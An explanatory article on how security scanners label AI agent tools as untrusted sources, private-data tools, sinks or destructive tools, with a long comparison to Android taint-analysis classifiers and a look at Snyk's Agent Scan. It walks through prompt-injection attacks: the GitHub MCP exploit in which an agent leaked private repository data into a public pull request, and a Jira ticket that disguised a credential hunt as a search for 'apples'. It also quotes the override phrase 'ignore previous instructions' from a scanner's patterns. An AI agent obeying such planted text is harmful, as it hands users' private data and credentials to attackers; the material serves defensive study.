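# Automated classification of agent tools as untrusted sources, private-data tools and sinks

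## What tool roles are and why scanners label them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are pieces of software that do things like fetch a web page, open a file, query a database or send a message. Each tool comes with a short written description, and security scanners read these descriptions to work out what part the tool could play in a theft of data. Some tools bring in text that a stranger may have written, some read private data, and some send data out. An agent with all three kinds of tool can leak its user's private data to an attacker who has no access to the user's computer. Labelling the tools lets a scanner flag this danger before the agent runs. Wrong labels can make the scanner miss the danger or raise a false alarm, and the labels often rest on a few lines of text written by the tool's own developer.

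### How an agent gets its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, for instance to read and write data in a user's GitHub account. The user's application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, connects to one or more servers and passes messages between them and the model.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, the application sends a `tools/list` request and the server answers with one entry per tool. Each entry contains the tool's metadata, which includes a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema (a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts). A developer may add optional fields, such as an output schema and *annotations*, which are hints about how the tool behaves, such as "read-only". The model reads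 the metadata alongside the user's request and picks a tool. The application then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, the server runs the tool's code, and the result is added to the model's context, the running text from which the model decides its next step.

Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, carries a copy of the metadata for `fetch`, a tool for reading web pages:

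| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `fetch` |
| Description | Opens a web address "from the internet" and can convert the page to markdown, a simple text format; a note to the model adds that it now has internet access |
| Parameter `url` | Required. The web address to open |
| Parameter `max_length` | Optional. The most characters to return; 5,000 by default |
| Parameter `start_index` | Optional. Where to resume a page that an earlier call cut short |
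| Parameter `raw` | Optional. Returns the page's HTML code in place of simplified text |

A person who reads the copied entry for `fetch` will soon realise that the tool can return text from any web page, including one planted by an attacker. In MCP, a developer can use the `openWorldHint` annotation to declare whether a tool deals with an open world of outside parties. But annotations are optional, and many servers ship without them, according to the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). Applications must also treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The entry for `fetch` has no annotations, so a scanner has to infer the danger from the word "internet" and a parameter that accepts any address.

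### The GitHub exploit of May 2025

Tool results enter the same context as the user's instructions, which makes *indirect prompt injection* possible. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in external data that the model will later retrieve, such as a web page, a document or a tool's response. The model cannot reliably tell the planted instructions from the user's because both reach it as text.

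The best-known example involves GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can post an *issue*, usually a bug report, on a public repository. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, and on a public repository everyone can read it. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the victim owns a public repository with a Pacman game and several private ones, and has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then runs as follows:

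1. The attacker posts an issue on the Pacman repository. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it praises the project, asks for more information about its author, adds that the author does not care about privacy, and requests a list of all the author's other repositories.
2. The owner asks the agent, running on the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetches the issues, comes upon the planted text and follows it into the private repositories.
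4. The agent writes what it found there into a pull request on the public repository.

The pull request gave away the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The software had not malfunctioned. As heise online points out, the server could reach the private material because it works with the user's own account. Invariant Labs, the security company that staged the attack, concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It used the term *toxic flow* for this kind of sequence, in which untrusted content leads an agent to misuse its tools. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack on a newer agent system, GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, that starts in the same way. An outsider posts a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository and pulls data from its private ones.

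### Three roles

The exploit needed three abilities: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to get information out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison identifies this combination as what he calls the "lethal trifecta". Role labels show which of these abilities each tool has.

An *untrusted-content tool* is one whose output may contain text written by an attacker. Examples include web fetchers, search tools and tools that read social media posts. A *private-data tool* gives the agent sensitive, non-public data. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, give `read_file`, `list_contacts` and `search_history` as examples. A *sink*, such as `send_mail`, can carry data to a place where an attacker can read it. Zhao and colleagues call these three roles external ingestion, privacy access and network access tools,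 while the security company Snyk calls a sink a "public sink".

Among the tools that GitHub (2026) lists for its server, `list_issues` can bring in an attacker's text, `get_file_contents` can read private code, and `create_pull_request` can publish it. But a tool can have more than one role. `get_file_contents` takes the names of an owner and a repository, so it can open a stranger's public repository, including any instructions the stranger left there, as well as the user's private code. This makes it both a private-data tool and an untrusted-content tool. Zhao and colleagues found two tools that had all three roles. One of them, `execute-command`, runs any command the agent gives it, so it can download a page, read a file and upload the file somewhere else.

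### Why people do not do this by hand

A tool's label means little unless we know which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol blog observes that `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Invariant Labs (2025) concluded that an analyst must consider every possible combination of the available tools, because an agent may use any of them at run time. Zhang and colleagues counted 41 tools in GitHub's server alone, which form about 2.2 trillion combinations. Role labels make it unnecessary to examine each combination, because a person or program judges each tool once and simple arithmetic combines the labels.

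Judging each tool once is still a fair amount of work. Zhang and colleagues list 117 tools for a GitLab server, 114 for Google Workspace and 73 for Atlassian. An agent connected to these three and GitHub has 345. Zhao and colleagues timed reviewers as they checked labels proposed by a language model, which came with a summary and reasons. The reviewers averaged 21 seconds per tool and took 50 to 60 seconds on complicated search tools. At those speeds, checking 345 tools would take two to six hours, and labelling them from scratch would presumably take longer.

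A patient security team could label a set of tools by hand once, but doing so for every user's particular mix of servers would be much harder. The official MCP registry held 18,770 servers when Zhang and colleagues counted. The labeling may also have to be repeated, since the specification allows a server to change its list of tools over time.

Having the user approve each call is an unreliable alternative because people tire of it, although the specification recommends that a person be able to refuse. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls this confirmation fatigue and notes that the prompt protects users only if they check the details every time. Invariant Labs reported that many users choose "Always Allow". The individual calls in the GitHub attack also don't look alarming, because a programmer's agent routinely reads issues, opens files and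 proposes changes.

### The flow condition

Let U be the set of untrusted-content tools in a configuration, P the set of private-data tools and S the set of sinks. A leak needs one tool from each, so a path for it exists only if

U ≠ ∅, P ≠ ∅ and S ≠ ∅,

that is, only if none of the sets is empty. Each way of choosing one tool from every set gives a candidate path. Writing |U| for the number of tools in U, there are up to

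|U| × |P| × |S|

of them. A tool with several roles counts in several sets and can fill more than one place in a path. The figure is an upper limit because some combinations will not work in practice: a sink may accept too little text to be useful, or the model may ignore the planted instructions.

Suppose an agent has four tools. `fetch_url` reads web pages, but only from a fixed list of news sites, some of which print readers' comments. `read_file` opens the user's own documents, `send_mail` writes to any address, and `get_time` returns the time and accepts no parameters. The untrusted sources are then U = {`fetch_url`}, the private-data tools are P = {`read_file`}, and the sinks are S = {`send_mail`}, while `get_time` belongs to no set. This gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 path, in which an attacker posts a comment under an article instructing the agent to read a file and mail it to them. Removing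 any one of the first three tools closes the path, but removing `get_time` does not.

Without the fixed list of sites, the agent could put a file's contents into a web address on the attacker's site and fetch that address, and the attacker would find the contents in the site's logs. `fetch_url` would then belong in S as well, the number of paths would rise to 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and removing `send_mail` would no longer make the agent safe. The real `fetch` tool has no such list in its metadata.

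If the labeller misses `send_mail` with the restriction back in place, S appears empty, so the product is zero and the scanner reports no paths. In a configuration with ten untrusted-content tools, ten private-data tools and one sink, the same mistake would hide 100 paths. With five sinks, missing one would hide a fifth of the paths, and the scanner would still flag the configuration.

The opposite mistake is to label `get_time` a sink. Each false sink adds |U| × |P| false paths that readers of the scanner's report have to investigate. That is one path in the small example and 100 in the larger one.

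Two standard measures separate these errors. *Precision* is the share of assigned labels that are correct. *Recall* is the share of tools with a given role that receive its label. If `send_mail` is the only sink but the labeller marks both `send_mail` and `get_time` as sinks, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/1. If it marks no sinks, its recall is 0/1 and its precision is undefined, because it assigned no labels.

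A scanner can report the wrong paths even when its tool labels score reasonably well. Suppose the labeller gets `fetch_url` and `read_file` right but labels `get_time` as the sink instead of `send_mail`. Two of its three labels are correct, and it finds two of the three true labels, so precision and recall over all roles are both 2/3. But the only path the scanner reports is an impossible one ending at `get_time`, and it misses the only real path, which ends at `send_mail`.

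Each combination contains one untrusted source, one private-data tool and one sink, so the share of true combinations that a scanner finds is the product of its recalls for the three roles. Likewise, the share of reported combinations that are true is the product of the three precisions. A labeller with 90% recall and precision for every role therefore gets about 73% on both measures for combinations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Language models may score lower, as Zhao and colleagues measured precision between 81% and 87%, depending on the role.

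### What metadata leaves out

The four-tool example gave the facts about each tool, but a labeller working from metadata has to guess several of them, even when the tool's description is accurate.

A scanner that works from a tool's description does not see the code, and Zhang and colleagues stress that many different programs fit the same description. For example, a tool for listing issues might return their full text or only their numbers, and an instruction planted in an issue would appear in the output only if the tool returned the full text. An output schema could resolve some of this ambiguity, but it is optional. Outside analysts cannot always inspect the code either. Of the 18,770 servers in the registry, Zhang and colleagues found 3,007 (16%) that offered a remote connection but neither a released package nor a link to source code.

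A tool's definition also leaves out the account's permissions. GitHub's server uses an access token, a key that the user creates and can restrict. `get_file_contents` is a private-data tool if the token opens private repositories but not if it opens only public ones, though the tool's name, description and parameters are the same in both cases.

A scanner has the most trouble telling who can write to the data behind a tool. Anyone can post an issue on a public GitHub repository, but only people with access can post one on a private repository. In December 2025 GitHub (2025) introduced a "lockdown mode" for public repositories, in which the server checks whether an author can change the code. The tool `issue_read` then returns an error for an outsider's issue and filters out outsiders' comments. With the mode off, the same tool can deliver the kind of text that started the attack of May 2025.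 GitHub's published entry for `issue_read` contains the description "Get issue details" and parameters such as the repository and the issue number, but doesn't indicate who wrote the issue. GitHub's read-only mode is easier to account for when labelling, because it removes the writing tools from the list and a scanner can see that those sinks are gone.

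## An earlier attempt: classifying Android methods as sources and sinks

Security researchers had earlier faced much the same labelling problem with Android phones. An Android app reads the user's location or sends a text message by calling *methods*, named pieces of code that the operating system provides. To find apps that leak private data, analysts use *taint analysis*. A program marks the data that comes out of certain methods (the sources), follows it through the app's code, and reports a leak if it reaches a method that sends data out (a sink). The program needs a list of sources and sinks before it can start. Android 4.2 had about 110,000 public methods (Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden, 2014, *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks*), and new releases kept adding more. There were too many to read by hand, so researchers trained classifiers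 to write the list.

### Two meanings of "source"

In Android work, a "source" is where private data originates. It corresponds to the private-data tool of the previous section, whereas the "source" of a toxic flow is the untrusted-content tool. The abstract of *InspectJS*, a paper on JavaScript code, traces the two meanings to two kinds of policy that taint analysis can enforce. An integrity policy forbids flows from untrusted input to sensitive operations, and a confidentiality policy forbids flows from sensitive data to untrusted destinations. Android leak detection enforces a confidentiality policy.

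A toxic flow breaks both policies in turn, because an attacker's text first steers the agent, and then private data leaves. The Android classifiers therefore tested only two of the three roles, private-data tools and sinks, so their results don't help identify untrusted sources.

### SuSi

Rasthofer and colleagues built SuSi, which classifies each method as a source, a sink or neither. It uses 144 features, most of them simple checks, such as whether the method's name starts with "get", whether it takes parameters, or whether its class name contains "Manager". Other features trace data inside the method's code, for example whether the result of a call starting with "read" ends up in the method's return value. SuSi learns from these features with a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points. Names were among the strongest clues.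 With only the signature and syntax of the code, neither precision nor recall rose above about 60%, but adding the data-flow features improved the results.

The researchers labelled 779 methods by hand as a training set, of which 13% were sources, 22% sinks and 65% neither. They tested SuSi by ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the labelled methods into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part had served as the test. Average precision and recall were both about 92%. They then ran SuSi on two Google libraries it had not seen, for the Chromecast television device and the Google Glass headset, and checked the output by hand. Precision was between 96% and 100% and recall between 88% and 99%, although the Chromecast library had only 18 sinks.

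SuSi also found methods that were missing from existing lists. One was `getCid()`, which malware was already using. It returns the identifier of the mobile-phone cell, which reveals the user's approximate location.

SuSi's definition of a source was broad. It covers any method that reads a changing value from a shared resource, even if the value is not private. A second classifier then sorts the sources into categories such as contacts or calendar, with "no category" for data that is not private. Later users complained of false alarms. *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation* (Samhi, Kober and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `intValue()`, which turns a fraction into a whole number and which SuSi labels a source. The label is wrong even under SuSi's definition, because the method reads no shared resource.

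### Adding the documentation

Samhi and colleagues thought SuSi's features captured too little of a method's meaning. Their classifier, CoDoC, uses a method's complete source code and its documentation. One neural network converts the documentation into 768 numbers, another converts the code into 384, and a third combines the two and assigns a label. They also narrowed the definition of a source, which has to return sensitive data such as a device identifier, photograph, contact or sensor reading.

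CoDoC's training set contained 1,015 methods: 231 sources, 130 sinks and 654 that were neither. Of these, 74 were well-known sources and sinks from the literature. Two of the researchers labelled the other 941 by going through the lists that SuSi had produced for Android 11. In cross-validation, CoDoC reached 91% on both precision and recall, against 87% for SuSi retrained on the same examples. The researchers also tested code and documentation separately with 14 algorithms, using a score that combines precision and recall. Documentation scored higher than code with all 14 algorithms for sources, but with only seven for sinks, where code scored higher with six.

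CoDoC then labelled 15,105 methods in the Android framework as sources and 1,061 as sinks. Samhi and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 of each and found that 90 of the sources and 56 of the sinks were wrong. Precision in these samples was therefore 10% for sources and 44% for sinks, compared with 82% and 93% in cross-validation.

To see how much this matters in practice, they ran FlowDroid, a widely used taint analysis program, with CoDoC's list on 500 popular apps. About 72% of the 71,211 flows it reported started at a single method, `StringBuilder.toString()`, which only returns text that the app has put together. That one wrong label produced about 51,000 false flows. A false sink in an agent's tool set also multiplies false flows, but on a much smaller scale.

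### Why the cross-validation scores misled

Cross-validation measures how well a classifier does on methods from the same pool as its training examples. All 654 of CoDoC's "neither" examples were methods that SuSi had wrongly classified as sources or sinks. CoDoC therefore learned to tell real sources from SuSi's mistakes, but it then had to label all other methods. The researchers took no examples from the methods that SuSi had classified as "neither", and they concede that these might have been more representative.

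Sources were also far more common in the pool than in the framework. Let π be the share of methods that are sources, r the share of those that the classifier finds, and f the share of all other methods that it wrongly labels as sources. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the training pool, π was 0.23 and r was 0.88, and a precision of 0.82 implies that f was about 0.06. In the framework, 10% of 15,105 labels gives roughly 1,500 true sources. If CoDoC still found 88% of them, there were about 1,700 among the 46,034 documented methods that the researchers had collected, so π was about 0.04. With f unchanged, the rarity of sources alone would have lowered precision to just under 0.4. Precision actually fell to 0.1, which requires an f of about 0.3. Rarity therefore accounts for much of the drop, and the rest came from the classifier mislabelling ordinary methods about five times as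 often as it had in the training pool. These estimates are rough because the sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but both effects are too large for that error to explain away.

The experiment by Samhi and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that supervised learning is unlikely to relate a single method to an abstract idea like privacy. They didn't try a training set with plenty of ordinary methods, which might have removed many of the false alarms.

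Their claim that "sensitive" has no settled meaning is better supported. In *DamFlow*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025) asked 43 graduate students to label 100 Android methods, and measured agreement as the most common label's share of the votes minus the share of minority votes. Agreement was 70% for sinks and 28% for sources, which means the most common label won about 85% of the votes for sinks but only 64% for sources. The two researchers who labelled CoDoC's training set had agreed on every method, but they were applying a definition from their own paper. A classifier trained on one team's definition of private data can score well against that team's labels and still seem wrong to many of its users.

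### DocFlow and labels from text alone

DocFlow is the Android project closest to a scanner of tool metadata, as it analyzes documentation instead of code. Tileria (2023) developed it in the doctoral thesis *Security and Privacy in a World of Interconnected Devices*, then published it with Blasco and Dash as *DocFlow* (2024). It relies on documentation because Google publishes the documentation for some of its libraries but not their source code.

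DocFlow converts a method's name, parameters, return type and description, along with the description of its class, into 768 numbers. A standard classifier (XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) then assigns the label. Precision rose as Tileria gave the classifier more text, and the description alone did worst. The training and test data came from about 3,000 methods, 35% of them sources and 21% sinks. On the quarter of the data held back for testing, DocFlow had 88% precision and 87% recall, compared with 79% and 77% for SuSi. Some of the labels in the data were only the predictions of earlier tools, so DocFlow's scores partly measure agreement with tools whose own labels were in doubt.

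Tileria also manually checked 195 methods that handle location data. DocFlow identified sources among them with 90% precision and 89% recall. For sinks, recall was 96% but precision was only 70%, because DocFlow tended to mistake methods that register a listener for methods that send data. In four closed-source Google libraries, DocFlow found between 85% and 100% of the sources and sinks.

These results are better than CoDoC's, but they come from a more favourable test. Tileria chose the location package partly because it contains many sensitive methods, which makes precision look better. Across the whole framework, DocFlow labelled 11,456 methods as sources and 6,367 as sinks, or 47% of the 37,692 it read. Tileria did not inspect a random sample of those labels, and given CoDoC's results, it would be surprising if nearly half of the framework's methods were really sources or sinks. Alecci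 and colleagues point out that the list also omits `getCid()`, the method SuSi's creators had used to show why hand-written lists were inadequate.

Alecci and colleagues abandoned source lists. Their program starts from the sinks, traces the data back to the Android methods that supplied it, and flags flows that are unusual for that type of app. For example, it would flag a calculator that sends out the phone's location, but not a weather app that does so. This approach cut the number of reported flows by around 92% and found more leaks.

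### What language models have changed

Systems increasingly let a language model decide what counts as a source or a sink while it reads the app. *AndroByte* (2025) starts from a list of sources but identifies sinks from context, whereas two older programs it was compared with needed a list of 82 sinks. In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), a model proposes sources and sinks from a project's code interfaces, change history and documentation, and a separate symbolic check validates them.

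In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) went further and gave the model no list or training examples. Gemini 3 Flash explored each decompiled app through a set of MCP tools and reported the leaks it found. They ran it three times per app and kept the leaks that appeared in at least two runs. On DroidBench, a collection of 190 small test apps, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.96, compared with 0.55 for FlowDroid in its default configuration. Most of the gain was in recall (0.95 compared with 0.42). Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can run on a user's own hardware, had an F1 score of 0.88.

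DroidBench is public, so the models may have been trained on it, but the result also held for five randomly chosen real apps. Gemini reported 17 flows in them that FlowDroid had not, and two experts who reverse-engineered the apps confirmed 16. Gemini also missed several flows that FlowDroid found.

That is a big improvement on SuSi and CoDoC, but only part of the improvement is in labelling. In the test on real apps, the researchers had added all of Gemini's sources and sinks to FlowDroid's list, so the 16 extra leaks came from better tracing through the code. The experts also judged only whether each flow existed, not whether it was worrying, so the dispute over what counts as "sensitive" remains unresolved.

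### What carries over to agent tools

As with Android methods, a labeller's score on a hand-picked set of agent tools can be far from its accuracy on the tools people install. Checking a random sample of the labels it produces on those tools would reveal the gap. A language model that labels MCP tools needs no training set, so it avoids the problem of a skewed one, which CoDoC had. It still needs a definition of private data, and the students' votes suggest that people will disagree with its private-data labels more than with its sink labels. Sinks may be harder to label among agent tools than among Android methods, however, because a tool for reading, such as `fetch`, can also be a sink.

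The Android researchers had better evidence than a scanner of tool metadata, which has no code to analyze. SuSi needed information about data flow inside the code to exceed 60%, and Gemini read the decompiled app. DocFlow's results suggest that text can partly make up for missing code, but Android's text is unusually good. Android's maintainers reject contributions that lack documentation, and contributors have a style guide for writing it. Tileria warns that, for this reason, DocFlow does not suit every project. *Bamboo* (2025), a study of which permissions Android methods require, still describes Android's documentation as chronically imprecise and incomplete.

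Android's platform developers wrote its documentation in good faith, to help people build apps. A malicious app maker could not reword the entry for `sendTextMessage()` to keep it off a list of sinks. But the developer of an MCP tool writes the description that the scanner reads, and can leave out details that would get the tool labeled.

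## Snyk's scanner: from mcp-scan to a catalogue of risk scores

Agent Scan, an open-source program from Snyk, uses this kind of developer-written text to label tools. It began as mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs released in April 2025, a month before it published the GitHub exploit. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the first version searched tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model, text that interfered with another server's tools, and changes made after the user had approved a tool. It did not label tools by role. Because these checks look for something wrong in a description, they would probably have found nothing in the GitHub exploit, where the tools came from GitHub's official server and became dangerous only in combination.

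Snyk announced that it had acquired Invariant Labs in June 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). On 29 July Invariant Labs added a preview of toxic flow analysis to mcp-scan. To find dangerous combinations of tools, the scanner now had to determine what each tool could contribute to one.

### From configuration file to report

In version 0.5, the last to use the original warning codes, a scan of MCP servers runs roughly as follows:

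1. The program searches the computer for the configuration files in which applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor record their MCP servers.
2. It connects to the servers, starting those that run on the same computer.
3. It retrieves the metadata of each server's tools.
4. It runs some checks locally.
5. It sends the tools' names and descriptions to an analysis service run by Snyk.
6. The service sends back warnings and role labels.
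7. Toxic flow analysis uses the labels to build a *flow graph* and looks for dangerous sequences of calls.
8. The program prints a report.

The scanner can get a local server's tool list only while the server is running, so it has to execute whatever command it finds in the configuration file. If the server is malicious, the scan starts a malicious program. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do little damage. By default, the scanner also asks the user's permission before it starts each local server. If the user refuses, the scanner doesn't retrieve that server's metadata, so the server's tools get no labels and can't appear in a reported flow.

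Snyk's guide does not detail the local checks, but *hunt-scan 0.2.5*, a scanner from a separate project called Clawdstrike, shows what such checks can do. It searches tool descriptions for 19 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", looks for invisible characters, and flags any tool with the same name as a familiar one like `read_file`. Text matching can detect a planted command, but not that `list_issues` may return text from a stranger. Clawdstrike's scanner gets its role labels only from a remote service.

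Agent Scan's remote service also works from limited evidence. Version 0.5 sends it tool names and descriptions. Version 0.6 adds details of the server configurations, with passwords and other secrets removed, according to the copy of Snyk's guide in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*. Snyk states that the program does not store or log what tools return when an agent calls them. The service therefore has to classify `list_issues` without seeing any of the issues the tool returns.

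Invariant Labs describes the flow graph as a model of the sequences in which an agent might call its tools. The graph also records properties of each tool, such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could serve as a sink. The analysis then identifies the sequences that would breach security and scores them. The flow condition from the first section can be checked without a graph, because it depends only on whether a path exists. A score could also rank likely paths above unlikely ones, but Invariant Labs does not explain how it calculates the scores.

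By default, the report showed only the top three tools that could take part in a toxic flow, according to the copy of the guide in MCP Directory's *Snyk Agent Scan*. The option `--full-toxic-flows` listed the rest. The shorter list is easier to read, but a user who removes those three tools may still have others that can do the same jobs.

### TF001 and TF002

The scanner has a code for each kind of warning, and two of the codes concern toxic flows. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines TF001, the *data leak toxic flow*, as the combination of an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a public sink. Its examples of public sinks include a tool that sends WhatsApp messages. Although these messages are private in the everyday sense, the tool counts as a public sink because it can send them to any phone number, including the attacker's.

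TF002, the *destructive toxic flow*, requires an untrusted-content tool and a *destructive tool*, which can do something irreversible such as deleting a file or sending money. The flow needs neither private data nor a sink, so an attacker can use it against an agent that cannot send data out. Snyk Labs' *Try Snyk’s Latest Innovations in AI Security* shows a sample report with one warning of each kind.

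If D is the set of destructive tools, there are up to |U| × |D| destructive paths. Suppose the four-tool agent from the first section also had `delete_file`. An attacker could then post a comment under a news article instructing the agent to delete the user's documents. This one destructive path (1 × 1) would remain even if the user removed `send_mail`. Destructive paths are also somewhat easier to detect than data leaks, because each requires two correct labels instead of three. With 90% recall for every role, a scanner would find 81% of the destructive paths (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 73% of the data leaks.

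### The form of the labels and the hidden classifier

Clawdstrike's program sends its scan results to an analysis server and receives four numbers for each tool: `untrusted_content`, `private_data`, `is_public_sink` and `destructive`. It shares several names with Agent Scan, including the data structure `ScanPathResult` and the setting `AGENT_SCAN_ENVIRONMENT`, which suggests that its developers copied Snyk's format. Agent Scan therefore probably receives its labels the same way. Clawdstrike's test uses made-up values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the four labels.

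Because the scores are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, someone has to set the threshold a score must reach for a tool to count as having a role. Suppose the unrestricted `fetch` tool, which can leak data through the web addresses it opens, received a sink score of 0.4. The scanner would treat it as a sink with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. If `fetch` were the agent's only sink, the scanner could report data leaks only at the lower threshold. Lowering a threshold can raise recall and never reduces it, but it usually lowers precision somewhat.

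The classifier that produces Snyk's labels is not public. Snyk hosts it, and the open-source program only sends it data and receives the results. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (August 2025) attributed the labels to "AI classifiers" that mark tools as destructive, sensitive or public, and added that mcp-scan identifies toxic flows with a labelled dataset. Snyk Labs did not name the model or explain how it made the dataset. The dataset may be a store of finished labels that the service looks up, examples for training the classifiers, or both. A store of finished labels would not cover tools that Snyk has never seen, whereas a trained classifier could guess their labels.

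### The Cursor and Jira attack

An attack that mcp-scan could not have detected prompted Snyk Labs' statement. On 1 August 2025 Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs, a security research group, published a way to steal credentials from users of Cursor through Jira, a system in which companies track tasks and customer requests. At some companies, an email to the support address automatically becomes a Jira *ticket*, so an outsider can plant instructions in one by sending an email. When a developer asks Cursor to deal with the ticket, the agent reads the instructions, searches the developer's files and sends what it finds to the attacker.

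The planted text told the agent to look for "apples" rather than credentials, and defined apples as long strings that start with "eyj", as many login tokens do. An agent instructed by its developer never to search for secrets might not have recognised this as such a search.

Snyk Labs assigned the roles as follows:

| Ability | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Jira tickets | Untrusted content | Anyone can submit a ticket |
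| Reading local files | Private data | The files may contain credentials |
| Making web requests | Public sink | The agent can put stolen text into a web address on the attacker's site |

These labels do not depend on how the attacker words the ticket. Tal (2025), in *These Aren't the Tools You're Looking For*, describes a blunter version of the attack, in which the ticket contains an open instruction to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send them to the attacker. A filter that searches for suspicious requests might stop that ticket but miss the one about apples. The tools have the same three roles in both versions, so a scanner that labels tools can warn about either one before any ticket arrives.

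But mcp-scan had examined only the MCP servers that users installed. The Jira tools came from such a server, while the tools for reading files and making web requests were built into Cursor. No MCP server listed the built-in tools, so the scanner had no metadata for them. Counting only the tools in this attack, it found 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 paths instead of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Snyk then extended mcp-scan to Cursor's built-in tools, which users could include with `--include-built-in`.

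The scanner would have missed this path even if it had correctly labelled every tool it scanned. A recall figure for the tools of installed MCP servers can therefore overstate how many of an agent's real paths a scanner finds.

Snyk's products still miss some tools for similar reasons. In November 2026, Snyk's tables of supported applications showed that its products found skills for the agents Amp and OpenClaw, but did not yet find MCP servers set up for either.

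### From issue codes to risk scores

Snyk later took over mcp-scan and renamed it Agent Scan. Version 0.4 added scanning of *skills*, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular job. Snyk still listed toxic flows among the problems that version 0.5.0 detects. Version 0.6 replaced the issue codes with scored risks, and Snyk plans to retire the 0.5 line.

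Snyk also sells a service for companies that want to check all their employees' computers. In November 2026, Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* described a pipeline that matches each local MCP server against a catalogue of servers Snyk has already assessed, and contacts only remote servers directly. Unlike the original, it does not start local servers, so it avoids running a malicious program in order to inspect it.

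Some local servers are not in the catalogue. The service marks these "Discovery only" and does not assess their risk. A remote server gets the same status if it requires credentials that the scanner lacks. The lack of a score does not mean that a server is low-risk. Servers that a company has written for its own use are presumably among the least likely to be in the catalogue, yet they may well handle its most sensitive data.

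Snyk gives each server it can assess a score from 0 to 1,000 on five *risk indexes*. Two cover manipulative language and hidden instructions in tool descriptions. The other three correspond to tool roles. *Untrusted content* covers tools that bring in material an attacker can control, such as inbound emails or issue trackers. *Private data* covers tools that retrieve data such as personal communications, financial records or credentials. *Destructive capabilities* covers tools that can change shared infrastructure, run system commands or move money. By default, Snyk raises an issue for any index that reaches 600. Lower nonzero scores still appear in the server's risk profile.

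Snyk also combines these results with other signals, such as the server's popularity, who maintains it and, where source code is available, code quality, into an overall MCP Risk Score. The overall score is a poor guide to toxic flows. The May 2025 attack, for example, used GitHub's official server, which is popular and comes from a well-known company. The individual indexes are more useful to a security team worried about such attacks.

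### The missing sink index

The documented indexes match the earlier labels except in one place:

| Role | Field in Clawdstrike's client | Snyk's index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | `untrusted_content` | Untrusted content |
| Private data | `private_data` | Private data |
| Public sink | `is_public_sink` | None listed |
| Destructive | `destructive` | Destructive capabilities |

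Snyk may still label sinks internally without showing the score to customers. The issue-code reference for version 0.5 still defines TF001, which requires a sink. For version 0.6, TypingMind's copy of the guide mentions neither sinks nor toxic flows, but it lists untrusted data, private data and destructive capabilities only as examples.

Customers therefore cannot check the flow condition from the listed indexes alone. Suppose `fetch_url`, `read_file` and `send_mail` from the four-tool example are on three separate servers. The first server might score 800 for untrusted content and the second 700 for private data, and Snyk would raise an issue for each. The mail server, which only sends messages, brings in no outside text, reads no private data, and does nothing on Snyk's list of destructive capabilities, so it could score zero on all three role indexes. Yet removing it would close the path,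 and many users could do without a mail tool more easily than without web access or their files.

The same two issues would appear if the agent had no mail server. The agent would then have no way to leak data, because the list of news sites stops `fetch_url` from acting as a sink. Both configurations would score the same on the indexes for untrusted content and private data, although only the one with the mail server can leak anything.

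Snyk classifies some sinks as destructive tools. For example, a tool that runs system commands, such as `execute-command`, is a sink because it can usually upload a file, and Snyk counts it as destructive. The destructive category does not cover tools that post messages, send emails or open web addresses.

Clawdstrike's client receives four scores for each tool, whereas Snyk's documented indexes apply to each server. A high score for a server with 41 tools, such as GitHub's, does not show which tool is responsible, though the evidence Snyk attaches to each issue may. A user needs to know which tool it is to disable it and keep the other 40.

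### How Snyk scores skills that read GitHub

Snyk's public audits of skills show the labelling more clearly than its documentation does, because each audit gives a score and a written reason. Snyk issues warning W011, the skill equivalent of the untrusted-content label, when a skill fetches or reads data from untrusted public sources. Several of the audited skills read data from GitHub, but their scores differ.

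The lowest scores went to skills that read code-scanning alerts, which GitHub produces when an automatic check finds a possible flaw in a repository's code. Snyk's *gh-code-scanning* (2026) gives one such skill 0.70 because it reads rule descriptions and file paths and uses them to create tasks. Snyk's *implementing-github-advanced-security-for-code-scanning* (2026) gives the same score to a skill that reads similar alerts and uses them to decide which problems to address.

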